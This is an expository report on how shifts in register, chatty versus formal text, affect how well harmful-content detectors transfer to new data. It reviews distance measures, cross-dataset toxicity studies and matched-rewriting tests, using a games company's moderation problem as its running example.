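*D*² = (*d*₁² − 2*r* *d*₁*d*₂ + *d*₂²) / (1 − *r*²)

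Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company scores involvement and informational density separately. Within each collection, the scores have standard deviations of 10 and 4 and a correlation of −0.6, because chattier texts tend to be less dense. The company compares the forum with voice chat and with players' appeals against bans, which address the reader directly but are full of nouns.

| | Involvement mean | Density mean | *d*₁ | *d*₂ | *D* |
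|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comments | 2 | 0 | | | |
| Voice chat | 12 | −4 | +1 | −1 | 1.12 |
| Ban appeals | 12 | 4 | +1 | +1 | 2.24 |

For voice chat, *D*² = (1 − 1.2 + 1) / 0.64 = 1.25. For the appeals, *D*² = (1 + 1.2 + 1) / 0.64 = 5. Both targets differ from the forum by one standard deviation on each dimension, but the appeals are twice as far away. The forum already contains chatty comments with few nouns, so voice chat continues a pattern in the training text. The appeals are both interactive and dense, a combination that is rare on the forum.

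The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares whole distributions instead of means. The company divides the scores into bands and records the share of each collection in each band, *P* for the source and *Q* for the target. It then compares each with their average, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

JS = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Most studies apply the formula to word frequencies, so their results depend heavily on topic. The upper limit also makes very different collections hard to rank. When Ranathunga and colleagues compared English with Sinhala and Tamil text, several different datasets all scored 0.68, almost the maximum of 0.69 when the formula uses natural logarithms.

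The last measure is the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell source texts from target texts. With equal numbers of each, 50% accuracy on held-out texts means the classifier found no usable difference. Researchers often convert its error rate *ε* into the proxy A-distance, one common version of which is 1 − 2*ε*. If the scores follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the best possible accuracy can be calculated from *D*. In the example, it is 71% for voice chat and 87% for the ban appeals.

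Such a classifier can detect differences that the other measures miss, such as unusual combinations of features. It should receive only register features. If its input includes the words, it may separate incident reports from forum comments by the phrase "case number" alone, and its accuracy will be a poor measure of how much their grammar differs.

None of these measures is exactly zero, even for two samples from the same source, so the company should also calculate each one between random halves of the forum sample to see how much distance arises by chance.

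### When the averages agree

Suppose the company is also considering emails to the support desk. Most are chatty, but one in ten is a formal complaint. The shares below are invented.

| Dimension 1 score | Forum comments | Support emails |
|---|---|---|
| About −30 | 0% | 10% |
| About −15 | 25% | 15% |
| About 0 | 50% | 40% |
| About +15 | 25% | 35% |

Both collections have a mean of 0, so *d* and *D* are zero. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.07, and the best possible classifier would tell the two apart with 60% accuracy. Yet a tenth of the emails lie where there is no training data.

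Suppose 10% of the emails are formal, and the detector has a recall of 0.80 on the ordinary emails and 0.20 on the formal ones. If harm is equally common in both groups, overall recall is 0.74, a small drop. But if 40% of the harmful emails are formal, perhaps because people who threaten legal or physical revenge like to sound official, recall is 0.56. Someone trying to evade the detector can also write formally every time.

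Coverage is the share of target texts that resemble something in the source, and it can matter more than the average distance. After a modest shift of the whole collection, every target text may still be close to many training examples, but target texts unlike anything in the source have no such examples. The company's forum test results provide no evidence about how the classifier handles those texts. Importance weighting can't correct for this, because there are no formal forum comments to give more weight to.

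One way to estimate coverage is to calculate each target text's Mahalanobis distance from the source mean, using the source's own covariance. If two dimensions are roughly bell-shaped, 99% of source texts lie within a distance of 3.03. If 10% of support emails lie beyond it, coverage is about 90%. This method can fail if the source has two separate clusters, since a text in the empty space between them would count as covered. Counting the source texts close to each target text works better in that case. Low coverage doesn't prove that the detector will fail, but the company can use these results to choose which texts to label first.

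### Separate profiles for harmful and harmless text

A single profile for the whole collection can hide the shortcut that causes the trouble. Suppose the training data contains 2,000 comments, half of them harmful, with these invented counts:

| | Involved | Informational |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless | 200 | 800 |

A classifier that flags every involved comment gets 1,700 of the 2,000 right, with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 20%. But it misses every threat in dense prose and flags every harmless chat. A real detector also responds to the words, so its errors would be less extreme, but it would still tend to miss threats in dense prose and flag harmless chats.

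Now suppose a target collection has the opposite pattern. Of its 1,000 harmful texts, 200 are involved and 800 are informational, while 900 of its 1,000 harmless texts are involved and 100 are informational. In both the training and target collections, 55% of texts are involved, so comparing the overall profiles shows no difference. Yet the same rule classifies only 300 of the 2,000 target texts correctly. Comparing the two classes separately reveals the problem, because the involved share of harmful text falls from 90% in training to 20% in the target.

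There is good evidence that detectors use involvement in this way. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) compared language models' labels with crowd labels on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments with no second-person words and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. All seven language models in the study flagged too many comments containing "you".

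The bias also distorts results within one forum, because replies address people more often than opening comments do. Second-person words appear in 23% of non-toxic comments that open a thread and 61% of those six or more replies down. Toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku, but falls by 0.12 according to the crowd. But Haiku did not show the bias in conversations between people and chatbots, so a shortcut that causes errors in one kind of text may be harmless in another.

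A classifier can also learn to use dialect as a shortcut. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes earlier work in which hate-speech models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive, after training on datasets with the same bias.

Separate profiles for harmful and harmless text need labels, which the company has for the forum but not for the targets. Without labels, it can still estimate a target's harmless profile, though not its harmful one, when harmful text is rare. If 1% of voice chat is harmful, then even if harmful turns lie two standard deviations from harmless ones, they move the overall mean by only 0.02 standard deviations. So the company can compare unlabelled voice chat with its harmless forum comments and get an early warning of false alarms.

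The harmful profile is harder to obtain. Han and colleagues proved that unlabelled target text does not in general reveal what each class looks like, except under a pure prior shift, where the source profiles of the two classes still apply. Otherwise someone has to find and label harmful target texts, and 1,000 random turns would contain only about ten. Targeted searches will find more, but the company should use several methods, such as player reports and keyword searches, because abuse has more than one style, as Clarke and Grieve found in tweets, and each method finds some styles more easily than others.

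### How well distances have predicted losses

The best-known test of these measures is a study of ordinary language tasks. Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, surveyed the measures in use and tested twelve of them. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to tag parts of speech, to find names, and to decide whether a review was positive. They then measured how much performance dropped when a model moved to another dataset, across 130 such moves in total. These are the correlations between distance and performance drop for seven of the measures:

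| Measure | Part-of-speech tagging | Finding names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon, on word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Rényi divergence, on word frequencies | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (best version for names) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| CORAL, which compares covariances | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Vocabulary overlap (a similarity, so negative is good) | −0.44 | −0.46 | −0.57 |
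| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

No measure was best on every task, but simple comparisons of word frequencies were competitive with measures based on a language model's representations. Cosine distance, although popular, was nearly useless. A correlation of 0.7 means distance accounts for about half of the variation in performance drops, while a correlation of 0.4 means it accounts for about a sixth.

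These results are limited evidence about register because the sentiment datasets, which were reviews of different products, differed mostly in topic. The team also removed stop words before comparing word frequencies. Stop words are mostly function words, and they carry much of the information about register.

The name-finding results include a real change of register, and the loss again depended on which register the model was trained on. A model trained on newswire had an F1 of 0.89 on newswire and 0.76 on telephone conversations, a loss of 0.13. A model trained on telephone conversations had an F1 of 0.75 on them and 0.55 on newswire, a loss of 0.20. The newswire model was as good on telephone conversations as the model trained on them.

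Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues also used silhouette scores to test whether each dataset was a distinct domain. These scores compare how close a text is to its own dataset and to the nearest other one. A score near 1 means clear separation, one near 0 means overlap, and a negative score means texts tend to be closer to another dataset. Nearly all the scores were zero or slightly negative. A dataset usually contains whatever came from one website or archive, which can include several registers. An email collection, for example, may hold both chatty notes and formal announcements. The team recommended grouping texts by their properties instead of treating each dataset as one domain, which is another reason to look at the spread of register scores as well as the mean.

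Researchers can also easily find a measure that works on a particular group of datasets. Van Asch and Daelemans (2016) note in *Predicting the Effectiveness of Self-Training* that researchers choose similarity measures by trying several and keeping the best, not on theoretical grounds. In *Predicting the Success of Domain Adaptation in Text Similarity*, Pogrebnyakov and Shaghaghian (2021) tested their predictor on targets it had not seen. They counted a transfer as successful if it reached 80% of the F1 of a model trained on the target itself. The predictor was right about every source for some targets and wrong about every source for two others. Every transfer to one of those two, PAWS, succeeded, partly because the model trained on PAWS itself had an F1 of only 0.26, and distance alone cannot show that a target is this hard.

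### What has improved since

*Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (Chang, Halder and colleagues, 2023) separates differences in vocabulary, sentence structure and word meaning. Its measure of structure compares sequences of parts of speech, which makes it the closest of the three to register. The paper uses each kind of drift to predict a model's accuracy on new text. Using all three reduced the prediction error by 15% to 48%, depending on the task, compared with assuming no change.

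Structure alone gave mixed results. In one task, models judged whether one sentence follows from another, in sources that included fiction, government documents and telephone conversations. Structure alone reduced the error by 19% on this task, as much as all three together. It increased the error by 46% for product reviews from different years, where the register probably changed little. This is some of the best available support for using register features, but the effects were small. Average accuracy on the sentence task fell by only 1.8 points, and models trained on fiction did better on government documents. Structure also could not reliably identify which individual texts a model would get wrong.

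Pre-training seems to have weakened the link between distance and loss. Ranathunga and colleagues found a correlation of −0.56 between Jensen-Shannon divergence and translation quality on new kinds of text for a model trained from scratch, but a much weaker relationship for pre-trained models. Conversational text was still a problem for their best pre-trained model, whose score dropped most on film subtitles, from 60.4 after training on subtitles to at most 56.9 after training on anything else.

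A pre-trained model can still fail when the training and deployment texts are extremely different. In Khiu, Toossi and colleagues' *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages* (2024), domain similarity was the most important predictor of translation quality. A model trained on 25,000 Sinhala Bible verses scored 38.5 on other verses and 0.9 on government documents. The company's forum and voice chat are probably much more alike than Bible verses and government documents.

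Methods that use the detector's behaviour as well as the text have produced the larger improvement. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used language models to predict which items an offensive-language classifier would get wrong, then ranked 15 US cities by the classifier's expected accuracy on tweets from each. The best predictor's ranking had an average correlation of 0.64 with the true one. On Amazon reviews, where accuracy hardly varied between product categories, the same predictor's correlation was close to zero. The study's "semantic drift" baseline had a correlation of only 0.04 on the tweets, but it compared the wording of labels and not the tweets themselves, so this result is not evidence against register distance.

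*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses signals such as a classifier's confidence to estimate the probability that each of its answers is correct, then applies a statistical test to check whether average accuracy on unlabelled data has fallen by more than a chosen margin. On satellite images, the filter never approved a dataset on which accuracy had fallen by more than three points. It made the right decision for 93% of comparisons on toxicity data, but all of that data resembled the source, so this wasn't a test on a new register.

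The filter assumes covariate shift and measures accuracy, which can stay high while recall falls sharply. It also assumes that confidence scores are as reliable on the target as on the source, but a register shortcut can break that assumption by making a detector confidently wrong. Pouget and colleagues suggest collecting a small labelled sample from the target to correct the estimates. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) shows how to combine such a sample with a large unlabelled one to estimate recall, the false positive rate and the AUROC directly.

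## What cross-dataset toxicity studies say about transfer loss

Researchers have often tested toxicity detectors on datasets not used to train them, and performance can drop a lot. These experiments seldom measure register, but in several of them researchers looked for properties of the data that predict the drop.

### How large the losses are

Gajewska (2026), in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, trained two language models on 800 labelled comments from Wykop, a Polish discussion site, and tested them on 174 Facebook comments about a controversy involving a female celebrity. A Polish version of BERT had a macro-F1 of 0.875 on other Wykop comments but 0.568 on the Facebook comments. HerBERT, another Polish model, fell from 0.830 to 0.507. Register probably changed little, since both collections are informal comments. The type of abuse changed more, from many kinds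 on Wykop to hostility or prejudice towards women on Facebook.

Part of this loss arises because the Facebook comments are harder to classify. BERT scored only 0.753 on them even after training on 693 comments from the same discussions. Of its total loss of 0.307, 0.122 therefore reflects the harder test and 0.185 reflects training on different comments, but transfer loss as usually calculated includes both.

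The two models also made opposite mistakes. Their F1 scores for each class imply that BERT flagged about 60 of the 174 comments and missed more than half of the harmful ones, while HerBERT flagged about 120, including two thirds of the harmless ones. Both were trained on the same Wykop comments, so any distance between Wykop and Facebook was the same for each. An auditor therefore can't predict from distance alone whether a detector will miss abuse or raise false alarms.

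How much performance a detector loses also depends on its training. Gajewska tested two Polish models that other teams had trained on broader safety data. HerBERT-Guard lost 0.063 between Wykop and Facebook, while Bielik-Guard lost 0.243. HerBERT-Guard's result is encouraging, but with 174 comments the margin of error is about 0.07 either way.

Sometimes almost nothing transfers. Brito, Dollis and colleagues (2026), in *ToxSyn-PT*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write more than 50,000 Portuguese sentences, about half of them toxic, and nearly all about nine minority groups. They trained a detector on this dataset, ToxSyn, and one on each of three collections of social-media comments. Then they tested all four detectors on every collection and on a Portuguese translation of ToxiGen, an English dataset of machine-written statements about minorities. These are the recalls for toxic text:

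| Trained on | ToLD-BR (Twitter) | HateBR (Instagram) | OLID-BR (social media) | ToxiGen, translated | ToxSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToLD-BR | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| HateBR | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| OLID-BR | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| ToxSyn | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The detector trained on tweets found 10 of the 2,472 toxic sentences in the ToxSyn test set. Its macro-F1 there was 0.35, about what a detector that never flags anything would get. A detector can also fail in quite different ways on two datasets and get the same macro-F1 on both. The detector trained on ToxSyn scored 0.46 on both the Twitter and the Instagram comments, but it found 17% of the toxic comments on Twitter and 51% on Instagram.

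A difference in register could explain why detectors did much better within the social-media and synthetic groups than between them. Brito and colleagues call the social-media text informal and the translated ToxiGen formal. But they did not measure register, and the groups differ in other ways. The social-media abuse is often explicit and impulsive, while many ToxSyn sentences only imply a prejudice. People wrote the social-media comments, and language models wrote both ToxSyn and ToxiGen. Any of these differences could account for much of the failure.

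### How class balance distorts macro-F1

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, tried to separate the loss caused by changing dataset from the loss caused by changing language. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, an English dataset of offensive language, and tested it without further training on MLMA, which contains posts in English, French and Arabic. Macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID and 0.431 on the English part of MLMA. Since the language was the same, they attributed this drop of 0.364 to the change of dataset. Scores on MLMA were 0.065 lower in French than in English and 0.177 lower in Arabic, which they attributed to language. They concluded that the dataset effect dominates.

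This subtraction doesn't work because a given macro-F1 means different things on test sets with very different class balances. MLMA consists of posts found by searching for words about identity, and only 11.8% of the English posts in its test set are inoffensive, compared with about 72% of posts in the OLID test set.

Class balance alone could account for about half of the 0.364 drop in macro-F1. On OLID, the detector's recall was 0.679, and its macro-F1 implies a false positive rate of about 10%. Out of 1,000 English MLMA posts, 882 are offensive and 118 are not. At the OLID error rates, the detector would miss 283 offensive posts and correctly pass 106 inoffensive ones. Only 27% of the posts it passed would be inoffensive, which would lower F1 for the inoffensive class to 0.42 and macro-F1 to 0.61.

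| Test set | Inoffensive posts | Reported macro-F1 | Macro-F1 if OLID error rates held | Macro-F1 if everything were flagged | Recall implied by the reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID, English | 72% | 0.795 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| MLMA, English | 11.8% | 0.431 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| MLMA, French | 20.4% | 0.366 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| MLMA, Arabic | 27.3% | 0.254 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

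Only the shares of inoffensive posts, the reported scores and OLID's recall come directly from the study. The MLMA recalls assume that the false positive rate stayed at 10%. On all three parts of MLMA, a program that flagged every post would have scored higher than the detector.

After allowing for class balance, the English score is 0.18 below what the OLID error rates would give, the French score is 0.32 below, and the Arabic score is 0.47 below. By the same subtraction, the dataset effect shrinks to 0.18, and the language effect grows to 0.14 for French and 0.29 for Arabic. These figures are rough because macro-F1 doesn't divide neatly into parts, but they no longer support the conclusion that the dataset matters more than the language.

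Ren and colleagues also name the class balance of the target data as the dominant factor in transfer between languages. Their main evidence is that retraining on MLMA posts raised macro-F1 most for Arabic (by about 0.40 to 0.43), less for French and least for English, and Arabic has the largest share of inoffensive posts and English the smallest. But Arabic also had the most room to improve because it started with the lowest score. If class balance were the dominant factor, Arabic should have scored highest before retraining and English lowest, but the order was the reverse. Class balance clearly affects macro-F1, but three languages are too few to establish that it affects how well a detector transfers.

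An auditor can avoid most of this problem by reporting recall and the false positive rate separately. When macro-F1 differs between two targets in the studies that follow, part of the difference may come from how many harmful items each target contains.

### What has predicted transfer

In a 2021 article in *Information Processing & Management*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner made an early large-scale attempt to explain the losses. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the performance of 1,698 classifiers from properties of the classifiers and the datasets. The most useful predictors included a classifier's performance on its own dataset, the categories of harm in the source and target datasets, and the share of the target's words that were new to the classifier. Detectors of toxic, abusive or offensive language generalised better than detectors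 of hate speech, probably because such language more often contains words that signal it.

The result for new words is relevant to register but hard to interpret, because a count of unfamiliar words combines differences in register with differences in topic. A voice-chat transcript would contain some words that never appear on the forum because players talk differently, and others because they talk about different things. The count also misses changes in grammar that involve only familiar words, such as a sharp rise in questions or in the use of "you".

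Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *DoDo Learning*, designed their datasets for comparison instead of taking whatever was available. They collected tweets to four groups of public figures in Britain: male footballers, female footballers, male MPs and female MPs. Each group had 7,000 tweets with the same four labels (positive, neutral, critical or abusive). The platform and the labels were therefore constant, though crowdworkers labelled the footballers' tweets and a small trained team labelled the MPs' tweets. The team trained DeBERTa-v3, a language model, on pairs of groups and calculated macro-F1 over all four labels:

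| Trained on | Score on the same groups | Tested on | Score on the other groups | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footballers | 0.654 | MPs | 0.576 | 0.078 |
| MPs | 0.682 | Footballers | 0.560 | 0.122 |
| Men | 0.718 | Women | 0.724 | −0.006 |
| Women | 0.722 | Men | 0.690 | 0.032 |

Changing the occupation lowered scores far more than changing the gender. Williams and colleagues then trained a model on each group alone and compared its scores on the other groups with the Jaccard similarity of the two groups' vocabularies. This is the number of words the vocabularies share divided by the number of words that appear in either. The correlation was 0.7, and they suggest using such measures to estimate transfer before paying for labels.

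The correlation of 0.7 is based on very little data. Four groups give twelve directed pairs, but Jaccard similarity is the same in both directions, so those pairs have only six different values, two for pairs with the same occupation and four for pairs with different ones. The correlation may show little more than that tweets to footballers resemble other tweets to footballers. Jaccard similarity is also a poor measure of register because it records only whether a word occurs, and nearly every pronoun and preposition will occur somewhere in thousands of tweets. The differences it picks up are mostly in rarer words, which depend heavily on topic.

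Variety in the training data helped more than quantity. A model trained on 3,000 tweets drawn equally from all four groups scored 0.701 on the combined test set, while models trained on 3,000 tweets from one group scored between 0.612 and 0.676. Quadrupling the mixed training set to 12,000 tweets raised its score only from 0.701 to 0.731. If variety matters this much, adding a few hundred labelled incident reports could help the games company more than adding thousands of forum comments.

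The largest recent comparison is between languages. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained a separate copy of Meta's LLaMA-3-8B on a hate-speech dataset in each of 14 languages and tested it on the other 13, giving 182 train-test pairs. Most of the datasets came from Twitter. Most of the test sets were close to half hateful, so class balance distorts these scores much less than it distorts the MLMA results.

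The scores varied widely. A model trained on Urdu scored 0.85 on Hindi, as high as the model trained on Hindi. The model trained on Chinese scored 0.38 on Arabic. It was probably giving nearly every Arabic tweet the same label, since doing that for every tweet in a balanced test set scores about 0.33, while random guessing scores about 0.5.

Bokaei and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values, between the transfer scores and three properties of each pair:

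| Property of the pair | Spearman correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the two languages' structure | 0.46 |
| Overlap in the years of collection | 0.35 |
| Difference in the number of hateful training examples | −0.19 |

The best predictor accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rankings. It measures the overall similarity between two languages, such as in word order, not whether the two collections of tweets are equally formal or interactive. The correlation for time covers only about 110 pairs, because three of the datasets have no dates. Each dataset appears in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and the study's very small *p*-values overstate how certain the results are.

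The properties also overlap. The English, French, German and Spanish datasets, which transferred well to each other, are in related languages, cover the same years and come from the same compilation of datasets. Other pairs don't fit the correlations. The Indonesian-trained model scored 0.79 on Persian, against 0.80 for the Persian-trained one, although the languages are unrelated and the datasets share no years. Bokaei and colleagues suggest that shared culture explains some of these cases, but they base this on a manual reading of examples.

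Like Williams and colleagues, they compared these properties with the score on the target rather than with the transfer loss. This makes an easy target look like a case of good transfer, so a study of transfer loss needs to account for how hard each target is. The English-trained model scored 0.96 on English and the Korean-trained model scored 0.75 on Korean, so a transferred model that scored 0.74 would have a large loss on English but almost none on Korean.

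### Style and transfer in grooming detection

Only one of these studies, *Luring as a Proxy* (Fan, Bassenge and Steinebach, 2026), measured style as well as transfer. It aimed to detect cybergrooming, in which an adult manipulates a child online for sexual purposes. Because real grooming conversations are scarce and sensitive, it examined whether a detector could learn from other kinds of manipulative, persuasive or threatening text.

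They trained a separate BERT model on each of twelve such collections, paired with an equal amount of ordinary conversation. The test set had 500 grooming conversations and 500 ordinary ones. They split each conversation into overlapping 128-token windows, used at most the first 25, and labeled the conversation by a vote over the windows' predictions.

Separately, they measured how closely each collection resembled the grooming conversations. For style, they used 220 features from LFTK, a program that calculates linguistic features of text, and compared the collections with six statistical methods. Under each method, the most similar collection got 2 points, the second 1, the third 0 and the rest −1. They scored similarity of meaning and of toxicity the same way, with nine comparisons for meaning and six for toxicity.

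| Training collection | Style | Toxicity | Meaning | Accuracy on its own data | Accuracy on grooming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading people to give to charity | −5 | −3 | −9 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Mental manipulation | −5 | 2 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Threats | −3 | 7 | −9 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Players of Mafia, a game of deception | 9 | −4 | −8 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Flirtatious dialogues | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
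| Debates on the forum Change My View | −2 | −6 | −9 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Advertisements | −6 | −4 | −9 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Marketing emails | −2 | −5 | −9 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Phishing emails | −6 | −5 | −9 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Flirtatious messages | −6 | −3 | 13 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Social engineering | −4 | −6 | −8 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Everyday persuasion | −6 | −6 | −9 | 0.91 | 0.39 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that style and toxicity matter more for transfer than similarity of meaning. They don't report correlations, but their scores give Spearman correlations with accuracy on grooming of 0.72 for toxicity, 0.40 for style and 0.06 for meaning. With only twelve collections, a correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so only the toxicity correlation is significant.

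The points system is crude, since it treats a close fourth place the same as a distant last. One of the six comparisons, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, directly measures how far apart two distributions are. Using that statistic alone, the correlation rises to 0.49 for style and falls to 0.61 for toxicity, so style may not be a much worse predictor than toxicity. Both results fit the hypothesis that similar style means better transfer, but a relationship this weak in twelve collections could easily be chance.

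In individual cases, similarity to grooming also did not consistently predict how well a detector performed. The Mafia players' posts were by far the closest to grooming in style, but the detector trained on them ranked fourth. The best detector was trained on conversations about giving to charity, which scored −5 for style. The flirtatious messages were the closest in meaning, but the detector trained on them did no better than chance.

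Length is a problem for the style score because LFTK's features include totals, such as word count, and the collections differ greatly in length. The grooming conversations have a median length of 4,976. The Mafia posts and the Change My View debates have medians of 9,893 and 5,939, and no other training collection has a median above 521. The Mafia posts and the debates are also the closest to grooming in style by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, but this resemblance may be largely due to length. BERT could hardly use length, since it saw only 128 tokens at a time. A register profile that used rates per 1,000 words and compared texts of equal length could give a different ranking.

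The toxicity score comes from running Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier, on each collection and comparing the results, so it measures how that classifier responds to the text. Rammouz and colleagues and Pouget and colleagues also had some success with methods that use a model's behaviour. The company could try something similar by comparing an independent classifier's scores on forum comments and voice chat.

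Two of the detectors did worse than chance when the team flagged a conversation if any one of its windows looked suspicious. The detector trained on social engineering had an accuracy of 0.06, and the one trained on everyday persuasion had an accuracy of 0.02. A detector that is wrong 98% of the time distinguishes grooming from ordinary conversation but reverses the labels.

A register shortcut could cause these reversals. One social-engineering example is a polite message from a supposed journalist asking for an interview. A classifier trained on many such messages alongside casual dialogue could learn to treat polished prose as a sign of manipulation. The ordinary conversations in the grooming test, many of them written by a language model, are probably more polished than the grooming chats, so the classifier would flag the ordinary ones. Fan and colleagues left the reversals for later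 research, and nobody has tested this explanation.

The same shortcut might have helped other detectors. The ordinary conversations in the training and test sets came from the same two collections, so a detector could do well by recognising those collections and flagging everything else. It could have learned to do this from the charity conversations without learning much about manipulation.

A detector's accuracy on its own data did not predict how well it transferred here. All twelve detectors scored between 0.90 and 0.99 on their own data, and the best of them, the phishing detector, had an accuracy of 0.50 on grooming. Fortuna and colleagues found that good performance on a classifier's own data was important for transfer, but their classifiers may have varied more in that performance. When every detector does well on its own data, small differences in accuracy are of little use for predicting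 which will transfer.

### Explanations that compete with register

Two datasets that differ in register usually differ in several other ways, and any of these differences can cause a transfer loss that looks like an effect of register.

Datasets may follow different labelling rules. To compare MLMA with OLID, Ren and colleagues counted every post as offensive unless its only label was "normal", so a post labelled just "fearful" became offensive. In the datasets that Bokaei and colleagues used, the Persian definition of hate covers attacks on political beliefs and appearance, while the Turkish one covers tweets that target, threaten or incite violence against people because of some identifying trait. Rules about quotation matter most for the games company. ToxSyn's annotators labelled a sentence reporting somebody's racist opinion as toxic unless the sentence also rejected the opinion. Under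 that rule, an incident report that neutrally quotes an insult would count as toxic. A detector that learned the rule would wrongly flag many incident reports, and the company might mistakenly blame the reports' formal grammar.

Topic is hard to separate from register because people discuss some topics mainly in certain registers. Tweets to MPs were longer than tweets to footballers, averaging 125 characters against 84, and most of the longest tweets to MPs were criticism. A detector trained on football tweets and applied to political ones therefore has to handle changes in both subject and writing style. Similar topics don't guarantee good transfer, as the flirtatious messages show. Bokaei and colleagues note that the English and French datasets contain religious and political hate, but Arabic and Urdu training data were more useful for detecting such hate in Persian.

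The share of harmful items can differ too. Williams and colleagues deliberately added abusive tweets to their training data, so that 16% to 34% of each group's training tweets were abusive. They drew the test tweets at random, and 1% to 13% of each group's were abusive. The share therefore changed between training and testing even for groups the models had trained on. It also differed between the two occupations. About 12% of the test tweets to MPs were abusive, compared with 3% or less of those to footballers, and some of the loss between occupations may come from this difference.

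Abuse also varies with its target. Insults about a footballer's performance have little in common with stereotypes about a religious minority, even if both appear in short, informal tweets. Transfer losses between tweets to male and female public figures were small, which suggests that a change of target can have little effect on a classifier's performance. Gajewska's results suggest that it can also cause large losses, although her misogynistic comments differed from the Wykop comments in topic and website too.

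Texts also differ in how openly they express harm. Bokaei and colleagues read examples that their models got right and wrong, and found that detection of slurs and death wishes transferred well even between distant languages. A Spanish-trained model recognised crude insults against feminists in Chinese but missed a historical allusion that blamed women for an emperor's downfall. The effect of openness could easily be mistaken for a register effect, because formal writing contains few slurs. A detector may miss threats in incident reports because the threats are veiled, not because the sentences are full of nouns. An auditor could check this by comparing how well the detector catches veiled threats on the forum and in the reports.

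What people talk about, which slurs they use and whom they attack all change over time. The correlation of 0.35 suggests that time affects transfer, but the evidence is inconsistent. The Indonesian-trained model did well on Malay tweets from 2022 and 2023, although its training tweets dated from 2018. Xin and colleagues saw no real fall in recall between earlier and later comments from one collection.

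The games company can control more of these differences than most researchers can. Its forum comments, voice chat and incident reports come from the same players and concern the same game. It can sample all three from the same weeks and have the same people label them under one written policy. Topic and target will still differ somewhat, because players may shout things over voice chat that they wouldn't type. To remove those differences, the company would have to express the same content in each register.

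## Testing a detector on the same content in different registers

Matched rewriting means writing the same content in several registers while trying to change nothing else. The two versions of the threat to visit another player's home are a matched pair. If the company's classifier flags the chatty version and misses the other, the topic and target of the abuse can't explain the difference. One pair is weak evidence, so the company would need a few hundred.

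### Making the pairs

The company could take 100 harmful and 100 harmless forum comments and ask people who know the game to rewrite each one as a voice-chat turn and as a passage from an incident report. A language model would be cheaper but may refuse to rewrite the worst comments. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had GPT-5.4 translate prompts for image generators into five English dialects, and kept only the harmful prompts that the model had translated into all five. A rule like this probably removes the most extreme prompts first.

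People then have to check that each rewrite kept the original's harm and meaning. Each person who rates harm should see only one version of an item, since someone who has just rated the chatty threat will tend to rate the formal one the same. Other people can compare the versions side by side for meaning. Some content will fail these checks whoever rewrites it. Many slurs, for example, have no formal equivalent, so the test covers only abuse that people could express in either register.

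The company should also score both versions for register. A writer aiming for official prose may add a few long words but leave the grammar unchanged, and getting the same verdict on both versions then doesn't show whether register affects the detector. Scores for single short items are noisy, but the average over 100 rewritten comments will show whether the register changed.

The harmless comments matter as much as the harmful ones, because a detector that flagged everything in formal prose would look perfect on that register if the test used only harmful text. The writers should also reword some comments without changing their register, because any rewording can change the detector's verdict.

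### Counting the flips

A flip is a pair in which the detector's verdict changes, and the flip rate is the share of pairs that flip. Nobody needs labels to calculate it. With labels, the company can separate helpful flips, which correct a mistake, from harmful flips, which replace a right verdict with a wrong one. Suppose it gets these invented results for forum comments and their incident-report versions:

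| | Flagged in both | Flagged only as comment | Flagged only as report | Flagged in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful items | 50 | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| 100 harmless items | 2 | 8 | 2 | 88 |

For harmful items, the flip rate is 35%, with 30 harmful flips and 5 helpful ones, and recall falls from 0.80 to 0.55. For harmless items, the flip rate is 10%, eight of the ten flips are helpful, and the false positive rate falls from 10% to 4%. The detector flags fewer items of both kinds in report form, so a lower threshold for reports might recover much of the lost recall.

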